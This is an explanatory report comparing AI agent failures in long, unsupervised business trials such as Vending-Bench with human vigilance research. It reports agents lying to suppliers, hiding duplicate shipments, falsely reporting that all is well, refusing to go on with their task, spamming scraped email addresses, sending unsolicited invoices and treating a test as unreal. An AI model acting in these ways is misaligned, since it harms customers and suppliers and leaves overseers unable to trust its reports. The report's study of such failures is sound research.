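# Human baselines for judging AI agent failures on long, solitary, low-feedback tasks

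## What is being compared, and why the conditions matter

An AI agent is a language model that chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again, with no person helping between steps. Researchers now leave agents alone with a task for hours or days and examine the record afterwards. This report calls such an experiment an agent trial. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied people doing long, monotonous, solitary work with little feedback, and people fail at it too. Anyone judging an agent trial therefore needs some idea of how people would have done in the agent's place, which the agent's record alone doesn't show.

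In an invented example, an agent runs a small online shop that sells mugs. Every hour it opens the order page and passes any new order to a packer. Now and then it also reorders stock or answers an email. Most checks find nothing new. The agent does this properly for 39 days. On day 40 it stops opening the order page, but it still answers every automatic prompt by saying that the shop is running normally. When the owner checks on day 52, eleven orders are waiting.

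Whether this failure shows that the agent cannot keep up a task for six weeks depends on how people would do under the same conditions. If the owner had put a person at the same screen for the same 40 days, with no colleague, hardly any news and nobody to notice a missed check, some decline seems likely, since people detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch (psychologists call this the vigilance decrement). Some people would have kept checking anyway. Others would have let the nine o'clock check slip to noon and then to the next day, and one or two might have quit in week three. Nobody can know the proportions without running the trial on people. The agent's failure would be evidence about the agent if none of them had stopped by day 40, but mostly about the job if half had.

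### The agent and its harness

Anthropic's engineering post *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models that use tools in a loop. A tool is an operation, such as fetching an order page, sending an email or waiting until tomorrow, that the model requests by writing a line of text in a fixed format. Software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The harness also supplies the agent's notes, reminders and limits.

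The model itself carries nothing over from one step to the next. "Every inference call begins from scratch," as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, and the model has only the text in its context window. The guide's example is a window of 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, with each token a fragment of about four characters. Some windows now hold a million tokens, but Osmani points out in *Long-running Agents* that even these fill up. In the mug shop, if each look at the order page adds 2,000 tokens, a million-token window fills up during day 21. On day 40, the agent is working from whatever the harness has kept of the earlier weeks.

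Harnesses deal with a full window in several ways. The crudest is to drop the oldest text. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an early test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine, passed the model only the latest 30,000 tokens. Another is compaction, in which the model summarises the history and continues from the summary. A harness can also clear the window and start again from a handover note. Most harnesses also let the agent keep files outside the window. All of these methods can lose information. Anthropic warns that compaction may discard a detail whose importance only appears later. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026), which draws on months of work with coding agents, lists that loss as one of four kinds of memory failure. It also describes a worse one, in which the memory system silently stops working while everyone still trusts it.

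Osmani cites Anthropic's comparison of a long-running agent to a project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. This fits the mug shop well. The agent running the shop on day 40 may be closer to a temp reading a predecessor's note than to someone who has worked there for 40 days. Anthropic also likens the context window to people's limited working memory, because models recall its contents less accurately as it fills. That comparison is limited, because a person who has lost track of Tuesday's orders still remembers that there was a Tuesday, while an agent may retain nothing of the day.

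A chat model ends its turn and waits for the user, but a trial has no user, so the harness sends a stock reply to keep the agent going. Backlund and Petersson instructed their agent to continue on its mission by using its tools. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norrelli and colleagues left agents on a simulated island for thirty hours with no assigned task, and used this reply: "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Often the agent receives no other messages, and the stock reply gives it no feedback because the words are the same whatever it has just done. The wording is also part of the experiment, since one reply requires the agent to pursue its mission and the other lets it do anything. One island agent, having built a monument, answered a string of these prompts with a single full stop each time. Cloos and colleagues labelled such spells "resting",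 which is reasonable when the agent has nothing it must do, but in the mug shop the same replies would be the failure of day 40.

The harness can also cause a failure or remove it. Cloos and colleagues found that with compaction alone, their agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops. Resetting the session every hour helped. "The agent went idle" is therefore a finding about the model and the harness together. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, recommend testing the whole system for this sort of reason. They concede that the result is a little odd, like deciding that a person has become more intelligent because someone handed them a calculator.

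### Long, solitary and low-feedback

The mug shop is long, solitary and low on feedback. These are separate conditions, and a trial that changes all three together cannot show which one caused a failure.

Length alone can be measured in at least three ways: clock time, number of steps, and simulated days. Backlund and Petersson allowed 2,000 messages per run, which is very long by step count. Most runs took five to ten real hours, and the longest-lasting model got through 222 simulated days. Slides from a talk published by AI Engineer (2026) list 2,000 turns for the test's successor, against 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks shown. For a person, though, clock time matters most, because hunger, sleepiness and boredom build up over hours. For an agent, text accumulates instead, and it does no work during an overnight wait between two steps. A person who played through 222 simulated days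 in an afternoon would therefore experience a few busy hours rather than seven months of tedium. The island trial lasted thirty hours by the clock, but hourly resets kept each session to an hour at most, so it was more like thirty short shifts joined by notes.

Solitary means that nobody is there to talk to the agent, check its work or take over. An agent can lack one of these and still have another. The vending-machine agent had no supervisor but could email simulated suppliers. The island agents had nobody, since their software sealed them off from the internet and from each other. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent called Claudius at first ran a real office shop alone but had many conversations, often with staff trying to talk it into bad deals. Company does not always help. Anthropic later gave Claudius a manager, another agent built on the same underlying model, and staff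 sometimes found in the morning that the two had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". The manager had many of Claudius's blind spots, which Anthropic attributed to the shared model. A human colleague brought in to relieve someone's isolation would at least have different blind spots from that person.

A task is low-feedback when the agent gets little information about whether its actions were right, even if it gets plenty about what happened. The island returned the position of every object after each action but had no score and no success condition. The vending-machine agent received a notice every morning of what had sold. Its feedback was thin in places but not absent, so readers should be cautious about blaming missing feedback for what went wrong. The mug shop provides worse feedback than either, because an empty order page looks the same whether business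 is slow or the page has broken.

### Which people, and in what circumstances

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the agent's task. A matched baseline is a human baseline in which the experimenter makes the duration, isolation, feedback, tools, memory aids and incentives as close to the agent's as possible.

Burnell and colleagues ask for part of this. They want people to have the same instructions, response format and tools as the system, and they want a large sample that represents adults with at least an upper secondary education. That seems about right for the battery of cognitive tests they have in mind, but it leaves out nearly everything that matters for 40 days in the mug shop. A volunteer with the agent's exact instructions and tools would meet their conditions by working for one afternoon, well rested, with an experimenter in the next room. The owner would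 still learn very little about day 40 from the result.

Existing baselines often fall short of even the milder standard. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites reviews that found small or convenience samples, different test items for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty. The vending-machine baseline was better than many in that the participant used the same tools as the models, through a chat interface, and had no prior knowledge of the task. But it tested only one person for five hours, and Backlund and Petersson say that a single sample doesn't let them compare how much people and models vary.

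Even a well-run baseline can mislead readers who mistake which comparison it makes. One comparison is with a rested expert. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, on the successor test, compares models' earnings over a simulated year with about $63,000, the amount that Andon Labs, the company behind both tests, estimates a strong human strategy could earn. No person actually earned that amount, and the estimate doesn't account for bad weeks, but it is useful for showing how much room for improvement is left. A second comparison is with typical people working in the agent's own conditions, including their bad weeks. Only this second comparison bears on whether a failure is peculiar to machines.

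The owner of the mug shop may care more about a third comparison, between the agent and an organisation. Few employers would leave one clerk alone for 40 days, so the agent would be replacing a staffed shop with shifts, a supervisor and a checklist by the till. But a lone agent differs from a staffed shop both in being a machine and in being alone, and agents can have organisations too. In Project Vend, some of the biggest gains came from forcing Claudius to follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting them. The manager helped less, approving lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. In a separate post on harness design, Anthropic describes giving the same request, for a program that makes video games, to a lone agent and to a team of planner, builder and checker. The lone agent's game did not respond to the controls, while the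 team's was playable, though its run cost more than twenty times as much. This is a single example, and the team had more planning and feedback as well as more members, so it is hard to say what made the difference. Still, it is a reason not to conclude that machines are worse than people when a lone agent does worse than a staffed business.

An invented example shows how much the result depends on the comparison. Suppose the agent fills 80 of every 100 orders over 60 days. A rested expert would fill 99, as would a staffed shop, while people working alone at the same screen average 78. The agent is then far below expert standard and unfit to replace the staff, but about level with people in its own position. A reader told only that the agent did "worse than humans" can't tell which comparison was meant.

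### Shared, look-alike and machine-specific failures

Suppose the owner does run a matched baseline, and some of the people also stop checking orders. That does not establish that the agent and the people failed in the same way, because the cause has to match as well as the behaviour. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, distinguish human-level performance, which is measured by scores, from human-like performance, which means showing similar errors and uncertainties. They add that a system can reach human-like judgments through internal processes quite unlike a human's.

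A shared failure is one that people also show under the same conditions and for a similar reason. Suppose a supplier's email gives 14 March as the delivery date, and on the morning of the 14th the agent promises a customer mugs that do not arrive until the afternoon. Backlund and Petersson traced most of their derailed runs to a mistake of this kind. A person with only that email to go on could easily take the date as guaranteed and do the same. If people in the baseline do, the mistake is shared. What the agent does after finding the shelf empty is a separate question and may well belong in a different category.

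A look-alike failure resembles a human one but has a different cause. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks early as it neared the limit of its context window. Engineers nicknamed this "context anxiety", and in a transcript it might look like a worker winding down near the end of the day. But the behaviour depended on the space left in the window, not the hours worked, and clearing the window stopped it.

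A failure is machine-specific if people working under the same conditions don't fail in a similar way. Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a Stockholm café, where it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that the agent had no record of past orders once they dropped out of its context window, which is a plausible guess. Café managers also forget orders, but rarely so completely, and they see the delivered boxes, which can remind them.

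Many cases will be hard to classify from the record alone. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent in San Francisco that dismissed an employee for lateness on 17 of 23 shifts, having lost track of the attendance policy it had written. This could be the same problem as in the café, or it could be what happens to any manager who writes a policy and never looks at it again. Only a comparison with human managers given the same notes and workload could settle which.

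Even if people fail in the same way, the mug shop's eleven customers still don't have their mugs. But whether people share the failure affects how to fix it. If people also stop checking by day 40, the owner can try what employers already do for them, such as shortening shifts or assigning a second person to the orders. If the agent's lapse only looks like a human one, a rest break may do nothing while a change to the harness fixes it, and that fix may not be needed for long. When Anthropic ran another model, Claude Opus 4.5, in the harness it had built to counter context anxiety, the model did not finish early and the resets were "dead weight".

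## Recording what goes wrong when an agent runs alone

The mug shop's owner knows that the agent stopped opening the order page on day 40. That is not enough to compare the failure with human behavior, because very different faults can have the same visible result. The agent may have concluded that the shop had closed, or it may have kept requesting the page in a format that the harness did not accept. A useful record of the failure includes what triggered it, what the agent wrongly believed, what it did next, whether it recovered, and what a check would have revealed.

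Suppose the log shows that the order page returned an error at nine o'clock on day 40, and that the agent then wrote in its notes, "Orders now come by email." The error is the trigger and the note contains the false belief. (Belief here means only something that the agent writes down or acts on as true, regardless of what happens inside the model.) The failure's course was twelve days of reports that all was well, and the agent did not recover. A check would have taken one request, since the page was working again by ten and soon listed the first of the eleven orders. The available check is easy to leave out of the record, but an agent or person who could have found the answer with one request has failed differently from one who had no means of finding out.

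The main danger in filling in such a record is hindsight. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined 2,518 records of agents at work. They counted a step as a mistake only if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task. By that test, the mug shop agent's first mistake was the note, because one error message is poor evidence that a shop has changed how it takes orders.

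Two annotators working separately agreed on the location of the first mistake with a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. So careful readers can locate it, though they will sometimes pick different steps. In about 43% of failed runs, Rahman and colleagues found no single decisive mistake, only a gradual build-up, so the accurate entry under "trigger" for those runs is a blank.

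### The delivery that had not yet arrived

Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested in the Vending-Bench paper (February 2025), so its results are out of date. The paper is still useful for practice because Backlund and Petersson quote the failing runs at length.

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its vending machine. It finds wholesalers, orders goods by email and sends a second agent to fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent has a context window of 30,000 tokens and can keep notes of any length outside it. Each model had five runs, scored by final net worth, counting cash and unsold stock.

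No single step is hard, and the better models could do all of them. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, and OpenAI's o3-mini with $907. Yet Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, and it sold nothing in at least one run.

The usual failure began when the agent misread the delivery date. On the morning named in the supplier's email, it told the second agent to put the goods in the machine. The goods had not arrived, so the restocking failed. Little had gone wrong yet, and the agent could have fixed the problem by waiting for the arrival email or checking the inventory that evening. Instead, it looked for another explanation of the error and began acting on it.

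In Sonnet's shortest run, which covered about 18 simulated days, the agent took the restocking error for a system failure. It wrongly believed that its goods had arrived and that the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the rule concerned ten days of unpaid fees. It searched for a support team that did not exist, wrote to imaginary executives and announced that it was closing the business. When the $2 fee kept leaving the account, it emailed the FBI's internet crime centre to report a theft. When the harness prompted it to continue its mission, it refused, writing that "the business is dead". It later wrote replies in the style of crime database entries, and in one it claimed that the laws of physics ruled the business out. It never recovered, and its last reply was empty. Checking the inventory after the delivery would have shown the goods, and by its own tally the agent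 still had $476 of its $500.

People remember the FBI email, but it came at message 359, and the agent had gone wrong before message 190. Someone who starts reading at the failed restocking will record an ordinary misreading followed by a long escalation, which Backlund and Petersson call a meltdown, rather than just the bizarre behavior seen in the email. The misreading and the escalation are separate things to compare with human behavior, and the two comparisons may well give different answers.

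The worst o3-mini run started from the same misreading, and the agent looked for someone who could resolve the problem. Later it developed what looks like a separate fault. It began writing its tool calls as ordinary sentences, saying that it was advancing to the next day without using the format that would make the harness do so. This continued for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended. The agent wrote as if days were passing, though checking the date would have shown that they weren't. The stock reply included an instruction to use its tools, but never indicated that its last attempt hadn't counted. A format error from the harness might have ended the episode in a step or two, although nobody tested that. This stretch needs its own record because neither "gave up" nor "kept working" describes it.

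Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed and that it could not continue. More than 700 messages later, it was still getting the standard reply and answered, "Please, give me something to do. Anything." It offered to write a screenplay about a sentient vending machine, then began narrating its actions in the third person, describing a listless agent that sighs and opens its inbox. In the inbox, it noticed the date on an email it had already seen. The supplier had sent the email after the agent's failed attempt to restock, so the goods had arrived. The agent restocked the machine and made some sales.

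If the experimenters had stopped that run at message 900, they would have recorded it as abandonment, meaning that the agent stopped work on a task it could still have completed. A record of abandonment therefore needs to include how long observers kept watching after the agent stopped. The check the agent had missed was small. Nothing in the simulated world had to change for it to recover, since the date had been in the inbox for hundreds of messages.

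Other runs began in nearly the same way but ended differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before the goods came, and decided that the supplier had cheated it. It then sent him daily threats of legal action, cutting the notice period from thirty days to one second. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it had about half its money left. In one run, Sonnet blamed its poor sales on the machine's location and began looking into permits for a new one. Most of these failures share a trigger and a first false belief and differ only in what followed, so counting them as four or five separate kinds would obscure what they have in common.

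### Activity, memory and the daily fee

Backlund and Petersson also looked for patterns across whole runs. All the models made markedly fewer tool calls a day after about day 120, the pattern that most resembles human fatigue. For the two best models, they attribute the decline mostly to the shrinking number of runs still going. If five agents make ten calls a day each and two of their runs end, the total drops by 40% without any remaining agent slowing down. The results for o3-mini are better evidence of a fatigue-like decline, because a long spell of near-inactivity coincided with a fall in net worth at around day 150. In a new trial, a decline would be easier to identify if each run were plotted separately with its end marked.

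The second pattern concerns memory. If agents fail because their 30,000-token memory fills up, models whose memory filled early should also have stopped selling early. Backlund and Petersson compared the two dates for nine models and found a correlation of only 0.167, from which they conclude that growing text cannot be the whole explanation. But nine averages are few, and one model strongly affects the result. On average, Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 but did not fill its memory until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. That doesn't prove that full memory explains the failures, because a model that uses fewer messages per simulated day would tend to reach both dates later.

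On average, Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled, and Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled. The text Sonnet read at each step had long since stopped growing by then, which counts against the idea that agents fail simply because they have more and more to read. The timing is much weaker evidence about forgetting, because this harness starts discarding old text once memory is full, so Sonnet had been losing its earlier history for weeks when it stopped selling.

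For the third result, Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for one small model, GPT-4o mini, and sales did not rise. The agent tended to get stuck in loops, waiting for the next day, and they suggest that it lacked the pressure of a recurring cost. They may be right, but the test covered only one model, with five runs per setting, and its results varied a lot between runs. Still, it makes it unlikely that the fee was holding this agent's sales down. A higher fee did do harm, since every run at $5 a day ended before day 100.

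### What newer models still get wrong

The successor test, Vending-Bench 2, runs for a simulated year and usually takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders, and is told explicitly that only its final bank balance counts. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

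The figures below date from late September 2026 and come from Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard and its post on newly tested models, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
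| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | $35 |

Even the best of these is well short of the $63,000 that Epoch AI reports as the estimate for a strong human strategy. But the top models now use their tools at a steady rate all year, and Andon Labs sees no sign of their performance degrading. A decline after four months is evidently not inevitable. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the models, because the notes and reminders improved as well.

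Models still "misremember prices all the time", according to Andon Labs. The Stockholm café's agent seems to have had a similar weakness outside a simulation. Landymore reports that it bought too much bread on some days and ordered too late on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. That agent had staff around it, so working alone cannot explain its mistakes.

Deceit is now a large part of what goes wrong. On day 200 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices for months. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been charged for. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. To distinguish deceit from bad memory, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning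 shows that it invented the figure on purpose. This rule would be useful in any agent trial. A lie to a supplier should be recorded, but as misconduct, because the agent was still pursuing its goal, and rather effectively.

Sometimes it is hard to say whether the agent's belief was false. In November the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had come 12th on Vending-Bench (*AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, 2026). The model recognised the test and recalled details from its paper. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a set-up and customers' complaints for exam questions. In a sense it was right, since the designers had put those setbacks there. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its suspicion may have made it timid, but we can't tell from its ranking whether it was timid or just bad at trading. The record of a case like this might have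 to list "none" under "false belief" and note that the agent treated the task as less than real.

### When an agent waits

Inactivity is harder to judge than a false statement, because an agent with nothing useful to do ought to wait. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a 72-hour trial of seven agents, each running on a different model. Each agent had $300, its own computer, a bank account, an email address and one instruction: "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Together they made 27,053 tool calls and earned nothing, apart from $5 that one agent paid itself. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the trial, and the one running on Muse slept for over 40 hours without a break.

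That looks like abandonment, and it may have been for an agent told to start now. But all seven businesses together drew only 11 genuine visitors, so an agent that woke up to check would usually have found nothing new. One of the more active agents, running on Grok 4.5, took hundreds of email addresses from a job-seekers' thread on the forum Hacker News and sent their owners repeated offers to rewrite their CVs. Another, on Qwen 3.8, sent 50 invoices worth $12,350 to strangers for work they had not ordered. Bottleneck Labs halted both and voided the invoices. An observer who ranked the agents by activity would have put some of the worst-behaved near the top.

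A later trial gives more direct evidence for waiting. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each set up five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. They had 77 hours and no human help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*), and the rules barred them from approaching strangers to find customers. All fifteen businesses lost money. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales and lost about $203 per business. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with no sales and a loss of about $89 per business.

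So the least active trader won, on a measure that rewards not spending. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports Andon Labs' comment that Astra had worked out that doing nothing would pay best, but more from pessimism than from data. Its inaction was sensible given the result but poorly reasoned, and a record should note the result and the reasoning separately. For any long wait, the record should state what the agent was waiting for and whether it checked its inbox when it woke. The mug shop agent would fail on both counts, since orders were arriving and it had stopped checking.

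Observing agents that have no task can also help explain idle spells. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's closing note from one cycle became its input for the next. Szeider told the agents in the prompt that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. The agents could store memories and message a human operator, who answered briefly but did not start conversations.

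The agent was not idle in any of the 18 runs. In seven, it gave itself a project. One agent on OpenAI's o3 devised a variant of an algorithm modelled on ant colonies, wrote code it could not run, and found four bugs by working through the program in text. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. One of these agents wrongly predicted its first action in the next cycle. In the remaining seven, the agent philosophized about its own nature. What the agent did depended heavily on the model. It took on a project in all six runs of GPT-5 and o3, and turned to philosophy in all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1.

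Ten cycles is a short time, and the prompt came close to setting a task. It described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose proactively what to explore. The agents were not really alone either, since Claude Sonnet 4 messaged the operator about eight times per run. The thirty-hour island trial, in which agents did fall into idling loops, is probably a better guide to how agents behave later in a run. Szeider's result still helps with interpreting other people's transcripts. When an agent in a vending-machine trial starts writing about the nature of its existence, it may be writing what some models write when nothing else is going on, rather than breaking down.

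### Common failures and memorable ones

Transcripts such as the FBI run spread because they are strange, so they are a poor guide to how often anything happens. The best evidence on frequency comes from two 2026 studies that classified agent failures in bulk. In one, Rahman and colleagues sorted 6,967 mistakes made by agents repairing software or operating a computer through typed commands. About 45% were faulty actions, such as invalid commands or a failed action repeated without any real change. Another 24% were planning mistakes, and 11% were reasoning mistakes, such as a false assumption about the state of the computer. Faults in ending the task, which include giving up too early, declaring a task finished when it wasn't, and failing to stop, made up 2.7%.

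On these figures, repetition is common and giving up is rare, though the runs may have been too short to show much giving up. They averaged about 30 steps, had a definite end, and ended long before tedium or a full memory could matter much. Faults in ending the task rose to about 6% of mistakes in the last third of a run, so a trial lasting weeks might well have more of them. The fine categories are also unreliable, because the two AI judges that assigned them agreed moderately well on the broad families (a kappa of 0.66) but poorly on the exact kind of mistake (0.30).

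An agent's behavior after its first mistake matters more to someone judging a solitary agent. In 69.5% of the runs with a mistake, the agent never solved the task, and in 38.5% it never acknowledged the error in its reasoning. When agents did notice a mistake, it was usually because of an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught their own mistake only about one time in seven. Mistakes also came in clusters. In software repair, 40% of the steps that followed a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3% of those that followed a correct one.

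This is a less dramatic version of the Vending-Bench pattern, in which an early false belief is followed by a long run of actions that depend on it. Agents repairing software recovered from about 76% of their first mistakes, whether or not they had noticed them, apparently because they could see from a failing test that something was still wrong. Agents operating a computer recovered less than a fifth of the time, even when they had noticed the mistake. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, although the two sets of tasks differ in other ways too and they describe the contrast as directional. Still, a person with no failing test to look at could get stuck for the same reason.

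The two studies seem to disagree about memory. Memory failures make up only 1.2% of the mistakes that Rahman and colleagues classified. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 records from four kinds of task and found that planning and memory failures came to dominate as tasks got longer. Part of the gap comes from method, because Wang and colleagues deliberately lengthened tasks by inserting extra steps that the agent could not skip or by joining several tasks into one. They also let one failed run count under several headings, whereas Rahman and colleagues gave each mistake one type.

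Definitions probably account for some of the rest. When an agent fails to use something it found earlier in the run, Rahman and colleagues classify this as "ignored evidence", a type of reasoning failure, but many readers would call it forgetting. It helps to check how a study classified such cases before quoting its figure for how often agents forget. Wang and colleagues also checked their AI judge against people on only 40 records, so their proportions are best treated as rough.

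They do distinguish the length of a task, which is the smallest number of actions that would complete it, from the number of actions the agent takes. This distinction helps with nearly every transcript in this section. Finding and buying a pair of headphones within a budget, for example, has a length of eight. An agent that spends fifty actions failing at a simple task has not been tested on a long one. By the same reasoning, o3-mini's long stretch of typed-out tool calls provides almost no evidence about endurance, since the agent was stuck on a single step the whole time.

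In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) found that agents did something unsafe in about 65% of runs in which they met a simulated error, such as a missing file. The escalation in the FBI run was unusual mainly because it was so visible. Most failures are harder to notice. In about 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the last step looked correct when read by itself. The mug shop agent's final message, that the shop was running normally, would have looked fine too. Anyone judging such a trial has to read back from the end to the last point where the agent's account matched the order page.

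## What happens to people on a long watch

Research on how people watch for rare events began during the Second World War with British aircrews who searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, which appeared as small blips on a radar screen. The crews were well trained and had obvious reasons to pay attention, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. Radar operators had been working eight-hour shifts, according to Noyes's short history of the subject. The Royal Air Force asked for help, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to find how long a shift should be.

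### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth's clock test (1948) reduced the watch to a very simple task. Observers watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface, one step every second. Twelve times in twenty minutes, or about 1% of its movements, the pointer skipped a step, and the observer had to report it. Some observers did this for two hours.

Detection fell after the first half hour and stayed low. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, calls the fall drastic. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on what this research means for tank crews, reports a fall of about 10% in the first 30 minutes and a slower decline afterwards. Some other laboratories found steeper declines. In two studies plotted in *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, observers' detection rate fell from roughly 70% to just over 50% within two hours. According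 to the National Academies chapter, the drop on most kinds of watch is complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

Mackworth also tried several ways of stopping the decline. Observers who took a half-hour break after their first half hour recovered completely. Telling people how they were doing, which psychologists call knowledge of results, reduced the decline or removed it. One group had to listen for a telephone while watching the clock, and did worse overall. But their detections rose sharply after a telephone message at the one-hour mark encouraged them to try harder. Another group had a second display, on which an aircraft would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals. Shalev reports that this had no effect.

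*The vigilance decrement* sums up these results by saying that interruptions and feedback helped, but urging people to be attentive didn't. The telephone result doesn't quite fit, because the message itself urged people on. The improvement may have come from the interruption, from hearing a human voice after an hour of watching a pointer, or from learning that somebody cared how the watch was going. The experiment can't separate these. None of Mackworth's observers heard the same encouragement a thousand times, but if a person in a matched baseline got the agent's stock reply after every check of the order page, that would seem closer to the danger-zone briefing than to the telephone call.

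### Sensitivity, criterion and lapses

The clock test counted missed signals, but people can miss signals for more than one reason. Suppose the mug shop's packer also inspects the mugs for hairline cracks. Early in the shift, the packer rejects 85% of the cracked mugs (hits) and 5% of the sound ones (false alarms). Two hours later, the figures are 70% and 2%. The packer now lets through twice as many cracked mugs but also rejects fewer sound ones. Tired eyes could explain the first change but don't easily explain the second, because someone who could no longer tell cracked mugs from sound ones would tend to reject more sound mugs.

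Signal detection theory, which psychologists took up in the 1950s, provides separate measures of how well a packer can tell cracked mugs from sound ones and how readily the packer rejects a mug. It assumes that each mug gives the packer some amount of evidence for a crack, which varies with scratches, glaze and poor light. The amounts for sound mugs form one bell curve, and those for cracked mugs form another that is centred higher on the same scale and partly overlaps the first. The packer rejects every mug whose evidence exceeds some cutoff. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the distance of the cutoff from the midpoint between those centres, and a packer with a high c rejects a mug only on strong evidence.

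Both follow from the hit and false-alarm rates. The function z turns a proportion into a distance along a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If the curves have their centres at −d′/2 and +d′/2, then z(hits) equals d′/2 − c, and z(false alarms) equals −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves d′, while adding them leaves −2c. Hence:

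d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Early in the shift, z(85%) is 1.04 and z(5%) is −1.64, so d′ is 2.68 and c is 0.30. Two hours later, d′ is 2.58 and c is 0.76. The packer can still tell a cracked mug from a sound one almost as well as before, but is much more reluctant to reject anything.

A packer whose eyes and standards haven't changed may still fail to look at one mug in five. Psychologists call this a lapse. Every mug goes through during a lapse, so hits fall to 68% (80% of 85%) and false alarms to 4% (80% of 5%). The formulas then give a d′ of 2.22 and a c of 0.64, which wrongly suggest that the packer has lost sensitivity and grown stricter.

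| Packer | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 85% | 5% | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| Two hours later, more reluctant to reject | 70% | 2% | 2.58 | 0.76 |
| Unchanged, but attending only 80% of the time | 68% | 4% | 2.22 | 0.64 |

The packer who is reluctant to reject mugs and the one who is inattentive catch nearly the same share of cracked mugs, but they need different remedies. Asking the reluctant packer to reject anything doubtful should restore the catch rate, though some sound mugs will be rejected too. The same request would do little for a packer who isn't looking. Slipping in a mug with no handle can identify the inattentive packer, who will let it through about one time in five, while the reluctant packer will reject it every time.

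### What declines during a watch

*The vigilance decrement* traces a disagreement, ongoing since 1963, about whether people on watch lose sensitivity to signals or only become stricter about reporting them. Broadbent and Gregory found that observers grew stricter over time without losing sensitivity, but hits didn't fall in that study, so there was no decrement to explain. In the same year, Jane Mackworth and Taylor had observers watch a clock hand that moved steadily and occasionally paused, and found that d′, a measure of sensitivity, fell. It fell even when observers had to choose between alternatives, so reluctance to report a signal could not explain the drop.

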